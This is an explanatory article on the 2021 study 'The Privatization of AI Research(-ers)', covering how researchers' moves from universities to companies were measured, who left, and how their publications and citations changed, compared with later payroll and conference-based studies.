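# "The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)": the 2021 study of AI researchers moving from universities to companies

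## What the study asked and how it followed careers through publications

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* is a study of how artificial intelligence researchers move from universities to companies. Roman Jurowetzki and Daniel Hain of Aalborg University Business School in Denmark wrote it with Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos of Nesta, a British innovation foundation. They posted it in February 2021 as a preprint, a paper made public before journal review. They wanted to know how many researchers were leaving, which ones left, and what became of their scientific influence. They followed each researcher's career by putting that person's papers in date order and tracking the affiliation, the employer or institution that an author names on a paper.

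The best-known early departure was in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup that had grown out of his laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) lists others who followed, including Yann LeCun, who stepped back from full-time work at New York University to direct AI research at what is now Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud. Such cases led to talk of a brain drain, a net loss of researchers from universities to companies. But a few famous cases cannot show how common the move is, or how many people go the other way.

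### Why the authors began with Timnit Gebru

Jurowetzki and his co-authors open with Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, two months before they posted the preprint. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, the text-generating programs that now underlie chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted, as Fortune (2020) reported.

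The disputed paper covered the energy that large models consume, the prejudice they pick up from text that nobody can audit, and how easily their fluent output fools people. It also warned of "misdirected research effort," in which other approaches get less attention because companies can make money from ever larger language models. Dean's stated objection was that the paper ignored too much relevant research. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and reported in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) that it cited 128 works.

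The case suits the study because Google had a commercial stake in the technology and a say over what its researchers published about it. Emily Bender, a co-author with tenure at the University of Washington, spoke to MIT Technology Review under her own name but asked it not to name the other co-authors, for fear of repercussions. If researchers move to companies in large numbers, fewer of them will be in Bender's position, which is the worry behind the word "privatization" in the title. One dispute cannot show how often companies obstruct research, though, and Jurowetzki and his co-authors measured only researchers' moves and citations.

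The study starts from an older literature in which economists offer several explanations for why companies publish basic research, even though competitors can read it for free. A firm with active scientists is quicker to recognise and use what outsiders discover. Scientists who care about their standing among their peers are easier to hire if they can keep publishing. And a firm that gets to a useful result first may profit from it before rivals catch up, even if the result is public. These reasons matter because the study relies on affiliations, so researchers at companies appear in its data only as long as their employers have reasons to let them publish.

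### Three explanations for the moves

Jurowetzki and colleagues consider three explanations for why a researcher would change sides.

One possible reason for a move is the researcher's own preferences. Some people want a higher salary or want to see their work in a product, while others care more about choosing their own research questions. If preferences alone explained these moves, universities could do little about them except pay more.

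Another reason to move to a company is the need for data and computing power. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples, works best with a lot of both, and large technology companies have far more than a university department. A researcher might prefer academic life in every other respect and still leave because their experiments are impossible to run at a university.

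The remaining explanation puts the initiative with the companies, which look for people whose work is already influential and recruit them.

These explanations can all be true of the same person. A company that offers a professor its computing clusters is both recruiting and removing an obstacle to the professor's research. Publication data record traits that fit one explanation better than another, such as a researcher's field or citation record, but not motives. A high rate of departure among deep learning researchers, for instance, would fit their need for computing power and companies' demand for their skills equally well.

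### From 786,118 papers to 60,701 researchers

The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, authors, affiliations and citations that Microsoft's software compiled automatically. The study used the 786,118 papers from 2000 to 2020 that had at least one of three subject labels: deep learning, machine learning or reinforcement learning. Nesta's *The Privatization of AI Research*, the project's public code repository, documents that choice. A paper on automated planning or formal logic, both old branches of AI, would be included only if it also had one of the three labels.

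Those papers carried 1,165,913 author names, a total that Jurowetzki and colleagues call implausibly high. Only about 294,000 of the names appear on more than one paper. Many of the rest will be real people who published once, often students, but some of the surplus comes from faulty author records in the database. Färber and Ao, who tried to repair those records in *The Microsoft Academic Knowledge Graph enhanced*, counted 243 million authors in the whole database in June 2020, more than its 239 million publications. They compared this with UNESCO's figure of about eight million scientists worldwide in 2013.

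Software has to match each new paper to an author who already has a record, or identify the author as new. It sometimes combines different people into one record and sometimes splits one person's papers across several. Common names are the hardest to match. Färber and Ao found more than 20,000 separate author records under the name Wang Wei, some for different people and some duplicates.

Duplicate author records are a particular problem for a study of job moves because they can hide a move. If a researcher's university papers are under one record and her company papers are under another, the data contain two short careers and no move. Changing employers makes this error more likely, because affiliation is one of the clues that matching software can use to identify a person. The opposite error, merging the records of a university researcher and a company researcher who share a name, can make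 it look as if someone moved when no one did.

Next, the authors separated companies from other organisations. The papers listed 10,381 affiliations, too many to sort comfortably by hand, so the authors used a list of terms typical of academic and government bodies. This put 80.73% of the affiliations, about 8,400, outside industry and left about 2,000 as industry. Any rule based on names will misplace some organisations. For example, this one would count a non-profit laboratory as industry if its name contained none of the listed terms. The study also counts government laboratories as academia.

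The study then assigned each researcher one affiliation per year, the one that appeared on most of that year's papers. This reduces a messy publication list to a simple sequence, but it hides divided careers. A professor who works at a company one day a week and lists her university on most of her papers counts only as an academic. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers in the United States held a second job outside higher education in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. They think this is an undercount because their records don't include consulting income.

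Finally, the authors dropped researchers they could observe for less than five years and those whose last paper appeared before 2015. A short record makes it hard to compare someone's work before and after a move, and a record that ends early misses the years of heavy company hiring. The two filters also removed many of the spurious names, leaving 60,701 researchers, about one in twenty of the original names. Of these, 89% stayed in academia throughout, 3% were always in industry, and 8%, or roughly 4,900 people, were switchers, whose papers first carried mainly university affiliations and later mainly company ones.

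The count can no longer be updated from the same source. Microsoft Research announced that it would support its academic services only until the end of 2021, and pointed users to alternatives, including OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Two of the original authors used OpenAlex when they returned to the subject with new colleagues in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025). OpenAlex also records publications, so changing the database does not solve the problem described next.

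### One career, counted and then missed

Take an invented researcher, Marta, who publishes from a university from 2011 and starts a job at a company in the summer of 2015.

| Year | Papers naming the university | Papers naming the company | Affiliation for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | University |
| 2012 | 2 | 0 | University |
| 2013 | 2 | 0 | University |
| 2014 | 3 | 0 | University |
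| 2015 | 2 | 1 | University |
| 2016 | 1 | 3 | Company |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | Company |
| 2018 | 0 | 2 | Company |

Marta passes both filters and counts as a switcher. The method dates her move to 2016, some months late, because papers take time to appear and two of her 2015 papers still list her old address. This error is small for a study that covers twenty years.

If her new employer did not let her publish but everything else stayed the same, the company column would be all zeros. Her last paper would be the leftover from 2016, which lists the university. She would still pass both filters, since her record runs from 2011 to 2016. But every year in it would be labelled "University", so the method would miss her departure and count her among the 89% who stayed in academia.

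If the same career had taken place two years earlier, her last paper would date from 2014 and the second filter would remove her. The five-year rule also removes a doctoral student who publishes for three years, then takes a company job and stops publishing. This is a serious gap, because many people choose between a university and a company at the end of a doctorate.

So the 8% is best read as the share of researchers who moved to a company and went on publishing there. The gap also skews the recorded destinations toward employers that publish freely, because a trading firm or secretive startup that publishes nothing cannot appear among them, however many researchers it hires.

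### What payroll records add

How much this matters depends on how many researchers stop publishing, and publication records cannot show that. Payroll records can, since people draw a salary whether they publish or not. Akcigit and colleagues criticise studies that rely on publications because researchers who leave academia drop out of the data "precisely when their trajectories become most interesting".

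Their payroll study also starts from Microsoft Academic Graph, but uses it mainly to identify researchers. For each author, they searched US Census records for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, and often found several. They also located the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers, then kept the candidate whose job records showed work there within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63% of paper-author pairs. They could then follow each matched person's employer and earnings every quarter, which gave them a panel of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

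Between 2001 and 2019, the share of these researchers working in industry rose 20 percentage points, from 48% to 68%. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose only five points, from 27% to 32%, so counting papers alone would have shown a much smaller shift. Taken at face value, the 2019 shares mean that academic researchers produced, on average, about four and a half times as many papers as researchers in industry.

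This is strong evidence that publications are a poor guide to where AI researchers work, but it does not show how many switchers the 2021 study missed. Jurowetzki and his co-authors counted people, and under their yearly rule a company researcher with one paper counts as much as one with ten. Someone who publishes less after a move is therefore still counted, unless they stop, or nearly stop, publishing. The payroll study has a more useful figure on this. Three years after a move to industry, a researcher's chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, compared with academics who moved between universities.

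The difference between the 68% and the 11% of the 2021 sample who were ever in industry doesn't measure the undercount. The 2021 sample is worldwide, while the payroll sample is from the United States, where many of the companies most eager to hire AI researchers are based. The 68% also covers only one year, whereas the 11% covers whole careers.

Industry also means something different in the two studies. In the payroll study, it covers every employer outside two official categories for colleges, universities, and business and computer training schools, so hospitals and banks both count. This matters because researchers over 45 who left academia tended to go into health care and social assistance. Jurowetzki and his co-authors, by contrast, excluded government bodies from industry.

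The payroll study counts anyone with at least one paper as an AI researcher, provided that AI is their main field of publication, and the label is permanent. A student who wrote one machine learning paper in 2005 and has maintained payroll software ever since is still counted as an AI researcher in industry in 2019. The 2021 study's five-year minimum would exclude that person. Whether that is an error depends on what one means by a loss to research. Many people in the payroll figure surely never intended to have a research career, but the 2021 figure surely leaves out many who did. Gaps in the payroll records also raise industry's share, because some doctoral stipends are missing and fewer academics are counted as a result.

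A second check also covers researchers outside the United States. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched authors at 89 computer science conferences with self-reported job histories from a professional networking site. This gave them an employer for every year, whether or not the person published, for about 150,000 researchers worldwide, about 45% of whom had lived or worked in the United States. They looked at moves to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Five years after such a move, researchers' paper output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of people who had taken tenure-track university jobs.

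That figure averages people who published somewhat less with people who stopped publishing. The 2021 study would still count the first group as switchers, but the second would look like Marta, whose company doesn't publish. These six companies were also among the more active publishers in the industry, so the loss is probably greater among researchers who went to other companies.

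## How many researchers left, where they went and who they were

Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers moved in both directions between universities and companies, but more left for companies than came back, and the difference grew over time. Moves from one university to another were still the most common.

Moves to industry were most visible at elite universities. Of all the moves AI researchers made out of the top five universities in the Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in selected science journals, 25% were to industry. This figure is a share of moves, so it doesn't show what proportion of the universities' AI researchers left. The Nature Index is also an odd guide to AI, because it leans towards the natural sciences and AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

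Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Princeton and MIT were among the universities that lost the most researchers to companies. Some of these have very large computer science departments, so they would lose many researchers even if their researchers were no more likely to leave than those elsewhere. Google and Facebook became much more prominent destinations after 2015. Both let many of their researchers publish, and a company appears in the data only if its researchers publish.

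Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin had earlier counted only professors, and found 221 at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year. The roughly 4,900 switchers in the 2021 study come from the whole world and a somewhat longer period, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of them were not professors. A professor's departure can still have a larger effect than another researcher's, because professors train other people. Miserocchi and colleagues cite Gofman and Jin's finding that students founded fewer startups after technology firms hired away AI professors.

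### Whether leaving became more likely

Akcigit and colleagues used US payroll records to calculate what share of AI researchers who had recently worked in academia now worked elsewhere. This exit rate rose from 2.2% to 3.4% a year through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, so departures did not increase only because the field was growing. At the lower rate, about 20% of a group would leave within ten years, compared with about 29% at the higher rate.

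Part of the increase was a recovery from a sharp fall in departures after the 2008 financial crisis. But among researchers under 40, the exit rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, which Akcigit and colleagues describe as more than a recovery. About 70% of those who left academia were still in industry five years later. Many of the others presumably returned to universities, though some may have dropped out of the records, for example by moving abroad.

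Exit rates are a poor measure of how many people go straight from a doctorate to a company. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at where computer science researchers worked three years after finishing a PhD. Of those who graduated in 2005, 26% were in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, and 5% were at one of the six big technology firms in the study. Of the 2020 graduates, 15% were in tenure-track jobs and 11% were at one of the six firms.

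The shift was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 computer science departments, which fits what Jurowetzki and colleagues found about elite universities. But companies may not have caused the whole shift, because the supply of computer scientists has also been growing. If universities don't create professorships at the same pace, the share of graduates who get one will fall even if companies hire none of them.

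### How the survival model works

Jurowetzki and colleagues used a Cox model to find out which researchers were more likely to leave. Medical researchers use the same method to relate patients' characteristics to how long they survive. Here it relates researchers' characteristics to how long they stay in academia before moving to industry. Each time someone leaves, the model compares that person with everyone who was still in academia at the same point.

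A researcher who never leaves still contributes information for every year under observation. This is better than simply sorting people into leavers and stayers, because someone with a six-year record has had less time to leave than someone with a fifteen-year record. The model expresses the chance of leaving at time t, for someone who hasn't left yet, as:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

In this formula, h₀(t) is a baseline chance that everyone shares, the x's are a researcher's traits, and each b is a coefficient that the model estimates from the data. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the hazard ratio, which is how many times as likely a person with the trait is to leave in a given year as a person without it, if their other measured traits are the same. A coefficient of zero gives a ratio of 1, meaning both are equally likely to leave.

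The coefficient for deep learning researchers was 0.568, a hazard ratio of about 1.8. It fell to 0.177, a ratio of about 1.2, in a model that also included citations and other factors. If other academics had a 1% chance of leaving in a given year, a deep learning researcher would have about a 1.8% chance according to the simpler model, and about a 1.2% chance when compared with academics who were similar in those other factors.

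The larger number describes who left, while the smaller one is closer to the effect of the field itself but may understate it. Deep learning became very popular in the 2010s, and working on a popular subject brings citations. If companies then recruited people because of those citations, the field was part of the reason they moved, and comparing only equally cited researchers leaves that part out.

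In the full model, doubling a researcher's cumulative citations raised the yearly chance of leaving by about 31%. The effect multiplies, so someone with ten times the citations of an otherwise similar colleague would be about two and a half times as likely to leave. Among researchers with the same number of citations, those who had written more papers were less likely to leave, so the researchers most likely to leave were those with a few highly cited papers.

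Men were about 1.2 times as likely to leave as women, again with the other measured factors equal.

These results are consistent with companies recruiting researchers whose work is already influential. They are also consistent with deep learning researchers moving to companies for computing power, though that effect looks modest after controlling for citations. Higher pay could also explain the moves, because highly cited researchers probably get better offers.

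### Coefficients that are hard to believe

"The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" also tests whether researchers with closer links to industry through their co-authors were more likely to leave. Closer links raised the estimated chance of leaving in one version of the model and lowered it in another. One would expect them to raise it, since a co-author at a company can recommend a person for a job.

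The probable reason is that closeness to industry co-authors has a correlation of 0.78 with how well connected a researcher is overall, where 1 would mean that the two always move together. People with many co-authors tend to be close to everybody, including people at companies. Few researchers in the data are near industry but otherwise isolated, so the model has little data with which to separate the effects of the two measures, and a small change in its other variables can reverse the result. (The correlation comes from a table with 83,002 observations and the Cox model uses 479,093, so the correlation in the model's own data may differ somewhat.) The study therefore can't establish whether contacts in industry lead to jobs there.

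The coefficient for seniority is even stranger, at about −13. Taken literally, it means that one more unit of seniority would divide the chance of leaving by more than 400,000, which nothing about academic careers could produce. Values like this can appear when a variable closely tracks the model's measure of time, as seniority would if the model measured time in years since a person's first paper. They can also appear when one unit covers most of the variable's range. The coefficient is reasonable evidence that junior researchers left more often, which later studies confirm, but not of how much more often.

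A larger gap is the lack of pay data, which Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Without it, they could not separate the pull of higher salaries from their other explanations.

### A hundred times likelier?

The 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that major technology firms benefited most. These findings agree with the 2021 results on citations and elite universities, and with the direction of the 2021 result on seniority.

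Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, report the follow-up's most widely repeated finding, that researchers with about five years' experience and some of the highest citation counts were 100 times as likely to leave for a company within the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. They say the model used data from nearly seven million papers, almost nine times as many as the 2021 study. That figure counts papers, not the researchers whose careers were followed.

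The two groups compared differ in both age and citations, so the 100-fold difference in their likelihood of leaving combines the effects of youth and high citation counts. The Cox model multiplies effects, so a factor of ten for each would be enough. Such models can also produce very large ratios for people at the extremes, where there are few real cases to check them against.

The figure also implies veterans hardly ever left. If it is a ratio of yearly chances, the average ten-year veteran's chance must be below 1%, since 100 times 1% is certainty. Payroll records show a much smaller difference by age alone. In 2021, the exit rate for AI researchers under 40 was 6.6%, about twice the 3.4% for all ages. Those records count every kind of employer outside academia and don't separate out the most cited researchers, so they don't refute the larger figure. But the larger figure compares a small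 group of highly cited researchers with a group that seldom moved, so it shouldn't be applied to young researchers in general.

### Pay and large firms

The payroll study includes salaries, which the 2021 study lacked. In 2001, an AI researcher at the threshold of the top 1% of earners in industry made $595,000 a year, in 2015 dollars. By 2021, this had risen to $1.94 million. The same threshold in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the industry threshold went from about twice the academic one to about five times. These figures leave out stock options that people haven't yet used, so the real gap is probably larger. Sanders and Schneier cite an extreme case, a reported offer from Meta to one researcher of $250 million over four years.

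Few people who left could expect anything like that. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics of similar age and field who moved to another university at a similar time. Three years later, the AI researchers in industry earned 63% more relative to those who had stayed in academia. Across all fields, the premium was 23%. Money is therefore a plausible reason for AI researchers in particular to leave universities, including those who weren't stars.

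Researchers care about publishing as well as pay. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. A company that lets its scientists publish can recruit some of them for less, which may be one reason Google and Facebook did so well at recruiting academics.

Young researchers increasingly went to incumbent firms, defined in the payroll study as firms more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. Before 2017, about 2.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for incumbents each year, and about the same share left for all other firms. The share leaving for incumbents then rose to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017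 and that today's large language models use. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, and large established companies had plenty of both.

The definition of an incumbent may account for some of the rise. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018. If the Census records date the company that way, the same job at Google would count as a move to a younger firm in 2016 and a move to an incumbent in 2019. The flat rate for other firms suggests that this doesn't explain the whole rise, because losing Google should have lowered that rate unless other firms hired more. Facebook dates from 2004, so it would have been too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the study, although it was one of the largest recruiters of AI researchers. The comparison between incumbents and other firms is therefore not a comparison between big technology companies and startups.

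### Accepted and rejected authors

Pay data don't show how much of the movement comes from companies seeking out researchers. Researchers who want to work at Google may choose topics Google likes, publish well on them, and apply. Their papers would then predict the move without causing it.

Miserocchi and colleagues got closer to the cause by using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its submissions, referee scores and decisions, including those for rejected papers. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning marginally acceptable. Decisions on papers with very high or low scores are predictable, but decisions on those in the middle depend a good deal on who makes them. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested this in 2014 by having some papers judged twice, and about 60% of the papers accepted the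 first time were rejected the second time.

Two authors with similar papers and careers can therefore get different decisions, partly by luck. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. For their main comparison, they excluded those already at one of the six big firms. They gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones, so that the two groups had the same average age, education, publication record and job history, and the same typical and lowest referee scores. They then compared how many in each group joined one of the six firms.

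Having a paper accepted raised the chance of joining one of them by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. "The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" summarises the effect as 2 to 6 points. Accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average than the reweighted rejected ones, so better work may explain a little of the estimated effect.

This is the best evidence that company demand is part of the explanation. Accepting a borderline paper changes what employers see without changing the author's abilities or need for computing power. It might also encourage the author to apply for more ambitious jobs, and it brings them to a conference where companies recruit. All six firms sponsored ICLR regularly. Meeting recruiters seems to have mattered a little. Students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) whose papers were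 accepted were about one percentage point more likely to join a smaller sponsor within a year, with no such increase for companies that sponsored the conference only in other years.

Acceptance had the largest effect early in a career. Among students and postdocs, it raised the chance of being at one of the six firms three years later by 9.4 percentage points. For other academics, including established faculty, the increase was around 2 points. That is still considerable, since only about 0.7% of academics in the wider sample moved to one of these firms in a typical year.

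Among students and postdocs, the increase lasted only for men. Accepted women were about 3 percentage points more likely to join one of the six firms right after the conference, but the difference then disappeared. One to two years later, they were about 7 points more likely to hold a tenure-track job, while accepted men were no more likely to hold one. These estimates are rough because this part of the study included only 728 women. They are consistent with the 2021 finding that men were more likely to leave academia. They also fit the payroll records, in which women's share of AI researchers has risen since 2001 from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

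## What happened to researchers' published work after they moved

In the data that Jurowetzki and colleagues used, researchers who moved from universities to companies averaged 4.23 citations, compared with 2.78 for those who were always in industry and 1.33 for those who stayed in academia. These averages don't show how moving affected citations. Researchers with many citations were more likely to move, so those who moved would have a high average even if moving changed nothing. Their average also includes work from both their university and company years.

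Researchers who had always worked in industry had about a third fewer citations than those who moved from universities to companies. This also suggests that company jobs were not what brought citations, since the researchers who had always worked in industry should otherwise have had the most.

### Comparing each switcher with a similar academic

"The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of moving from the traits of the people who moved. This method compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a similar group that did not undergo it. The study matched each switcher to an academic who never moved, was of the same gender and in the same field, and had similar yearly averages for papers and citations and a similar number of years in the data. It then assigned the academic a pretend moving date, so that both careers had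 a before and an after.

"The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" measured success by citation rank, which places each researcher among all researchers in a given year on a scale from 0 (fewest citations) to 1 (most). With raw counts, a few very highly cited researchers would dominate the averages.

If Marta, the invented researcher who moved to a company in 2016, had an average rank of 0.70 before the move and 0.80 after it, she gained 0.10. If her match, Elena, stayed at her university and went from 0.70 to 0.75 over the same years, she gained 0.05. The estimated effect of moving is the difference between their gains, 0.05. This estimate is right only if Marta would also have gained 0.05 had she stayed at her university.

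After moving to companies, researchers ranked 5.0 percentile points higher than expected from the change among matched academics. In a field of 1,000 people, that is equivalent to moving from 300th place to 250th.

A second version of the model allowed the effect to change over time. It put the switchers' lead at 0.080 right after the move, shrinking by 0.007 a year:

lead after t years = 0.080 − 0.007t

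(The text of the study calls the yearly coefficient positive at one point, but this is a slip.) The lead reaches zero when t is 0.080/0.007, or about 11 years. Jurowetzki and colleagues say roughly ten. Their data end in 2020, which limits how long they could follow anyone:

| Years since the move | Estimated lead, in percentile points | Latest move they could follow for that long |
|---|---|---|
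| 0 | 8.0 | 2020 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 2017 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2015 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2012 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2010 |
| 12 | −0.4 | 2008 |

Researchers who joined Google or Facebook in the surge after 2015 could not have reached even the halfway point by 2020. By the study's estimates, they were still ahead of their matches when the data ended. The average lead of 5 points equals the formula's value a little over four years after a move, which suggests that most of the observations come from the early years.

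The claim that the lead disappears rests on a small number of people who moved by about 2010, before the boom in deep learning, and on the assumption that the lead keeps shrinking at the same rate. If early movers gained less than later ones, the fitted line would slope down even if nobody's lead had shrunk. Other researchers tend to omit this caveat when they cite the result. Miserocchi and colleagues, for example, describe it as "only a temporary increase in citations".

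The yearly loss is also relative to the matched academics, whose rank rose by about 0.008 a year after their pretend moving dates. The switchers' own rank still rose by about 0.001 a year, so their standing levelled off rather than declined while the academics caught up.

### Problems with the comparison

Jurowetzki and colleagues matched people on their mean yearly papers and citations, but they don't say whether these averages cover only the years before the move. If the averages cover whole careers, the matching could pair researchers whose records were very different before the move. Suppose Marta averaged 2 citations a year before her move and 10 a year after it, for an overall average of 6. She could be matched with an academic who had a steady 6 citations a year throughout. The comparison would then attribute Marta's whole rise to her move, even if her citations had begun climbing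 years earlier.

Using only the years before the move would be better but would still miss trends, since two researchers can have the same average while one is improving and the other is declining. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who later joined one of six big technology firms had been increasing their AI output faster than researchers who later took tenure-track jobs. Many people seem to move when their careers are already improving, so they may have gained some of the initial 8-point lead even without moving.

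Old papers could explain another part of the early lead. A paper that Marta wrote at her university in 2015 continues to collect citations after she leaves. The study's outcome is also a three-year moving average, so results from her university years can affect the figures for her first years at the company. Both would produce an early lead that fades, even if the company had no effect on the quality of her new work.

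Researchers who stopped publishing after they moved may also distort the comparison, because the study could not identify them as switchers. Some of them could have ended up in the comparison group, where their declining citations would make the switchers look better. They can't have dominated that group, because the matched academics' average rank rose.

### Why the lead might shrink

A shrinking lead could mean that switchers published fewer papers, published weaker ones, or did equally good work that their employers kept secret, and citation rank alone doesn't show which.

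Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest two causes. Companies may steer researchers towards work that serves the business, which other scientists have less reason to cite, or the researchers may burn out. Under the first explanation, researchers are still productive but less of their work reaches other scientists, whereas burnout would mean they produce less.

### Papers and patents

Akcigit and colleagues provide better evidence on this, because their payroll records cover people who stopped publishing. They compared academics who went to industry between 2004 and 2018 with similar academics who changed universities. Other movers make a fairer comparison than people who stayed, because changing jobs disrupts anyone's work and people willing to move may differ from those who aren't. Akcigit and colleagues also left out the year before each move, when people may already be winding down or looking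 for a new job.

The number of papers fell steadily. Compared with academics who changed universities, those who went to industry published about 25% fewer papers in the year of the move, 49% fewer a year later, 59% fewer after two years and 64% fewer after three. A gradual fall would be expected if papers begun at a university were still coming out for a year or two after the author left. University work may therefore have contributed to the early citation lead in the 2021 study.

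Researchers who went to industry had published an average of 2.09 papers a year before moving, so a 64% fall would leave them with about 0.75. The comparison group had started higher, at 3.39 papers a year. Difference-in-differences allows for different starting levels as long as the two groups were on similar trends, and the study found no sign that the trends differed.

Patents rose by 530% over the same three years, but from a low base, because AI researchers at universities hardly patented at all. Those who later went to industry had averaged 0.06 patents a year, or about one every 17 years. The increase takes that to about 0.38 a year, or one every two and a half years. The chance of having any patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, from about 4% to about 10%.

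Small starting numbers also make the 530% figure imprecise, although the direction of the change is clear. The 95% confidence interval runs from a little over double the original rate to about 18 times it.

The average researcher who moved published about 1.3 fewer papers a year and gained about a third of a patent. Patents clearly didn't replace papers one for one, though the two don't represent equal amounts of work. Much of these researchers' work at companies presumably went into products or internal research and appeared in neither papers nor patents.

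These findings are consistent with the 2021 result, because Akcigit and colleagues counted papers and patents, while Jurowetzki and colleagues measured citations. Someone can publish half as much and keep a high citation rank thanks to older papers or a few highly cited new ones. But the later figures help explain the shrinking lead, which is probably due in large part to researchers publishing fewer papers. The rise in patents fits a change in priorities better than burnout, though burnout could still be common among the many people who published less and patented nothing.

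### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that people who joined the six big firms published about 57% less research overall after five years. Compared with people who took tenure-track jobs, those who joined the firms published 46% fewer papers at AI conferences and about 65% fewer at other computer science conferences.

The losses per person are small in absolute terms because most researchers don't publish at these conferences every year. In the year before they joined a company, the movers averaged about 0.21 AI papers and 0.28 other papers each. Five years later, the yearly loss per person was about 0.10 AI papers and 0.18 others. "The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" estimates the total loss at 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers a year, which matches those per-person losses if they applied to roughly 10,700 researchers.

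They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation that could be wrong in either direction. If researchers publish more than usual just before a move in order to attract an offer, the later fall looks too large. If the movers were on a steeper upward path that would have continued at a university, the true loss is larger than the estimate.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes everyone who joined the firms would otherwise have published like someone with a tenure-track job. There may not have been enough of those jobs, since the share of new PhDs who got one was already falling. Many would have ended up at smaller companies or in temporary university posts. The total may also count a missing paper twice if two people who would have written it together both join Google, and if only one joins, the other may still write it. The estimate of 1,050 is therefore better read as a sign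 of scale than as a count of papers that universities would have produced.

The fall was largest in core AI and computer vision and smallest in natural language processing, the branch that deals with text and speech. Miserocchi and colleagues speculate that the general fall occurred because companies kept secret the results that a university would have published. They think the fall was smaller in natural language processing because large language models need computing power and data that companies have and universities lack. If so, moving may have let some researchers in that field do work worth publishing that they couldn't have done before.

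### Whether the new papers were any good

Miserocchi and colleagues also looked at citations. They assigned each paper to the year it came out and counted only the citations it received in the next three years, so citations to a successful paper that a researcher published while at a university don't count toward their years at a company.

Before joining one of the six firms, researchers had about a 26% chance in a given year of publishing something that others later cited. Five years after the move, that chance had fallen by 11 percentage points relative to people in tenure-track jobs. But their chance of publishing an AI paper among the top 10% by citations rose by 0.4 points from 0.8%, a 50% increase that amounts to about four more people in every thousand. In the rest of computer science, the chance of publishing such a highly cited paper fell by about 0.4 points, from 1.5%.

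More of these researchers had no public output, but slightly more had a big success in AI. The successes are consistent with the early citation lead in the 2021 study, which covered only people who kept publishing. The successes show no clear sign of fading within five years, but the 2021 estimates also had switchers ahead after five years.

The 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved. The 2021 study also found a longer-term decline, but after an initial gain that the follow-up did not find. The follow-up's result is hard to reconcile with the rise in highly cited AI papers, though both can be true, because average impact can fall while a few people do better than ever, and the six firms have resources that most other employers don't. Citations from colleagues at the same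 firm may also have contributed to some of the successes, a possibility that Miserocchi and colleagues plan to check.

A novel paper, one that combines ideas nobody had put together before, can attract fewer readers than a small improvement to a popular method. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that teams made up entirely of industry researchers were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. Entirely academic teams were more likely to produce unconventional work. Both differences remained after the study accounted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Mixed teams had the most impact, but their work was less novel than that of academic teams.

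Those results fit the follow-up's finding on novelty, but they compare different teams, not the same people before and after a move. Researchers who are less drawn to unusual ideas may be more likely to choose company jobs, which could explain the difference even if the jobs didn't change anyone's work. The follow-up tracked individuals, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of moving, although people's work may also become less novel as they get older, wherever they work.

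## Whether company hiring narrows AI research, and how the study is used in debates on concentration

Jurowetzki and colleagues argue that company hiring narrows AI research, but they measured only researchers' moves and citations, not the topics of their papers. Even if a researcher's papers become less novel after a move, the field as a whole may not cover fewer topics.

They argue that companies have most reason to pay for research that might improve their products, and that the largest companies also gain most from methods that need a lot of data and computing power. In their view, as researchers join these companies, more of the field's effort goes into deep learning, and alternatives with less commercial promise get less attention.

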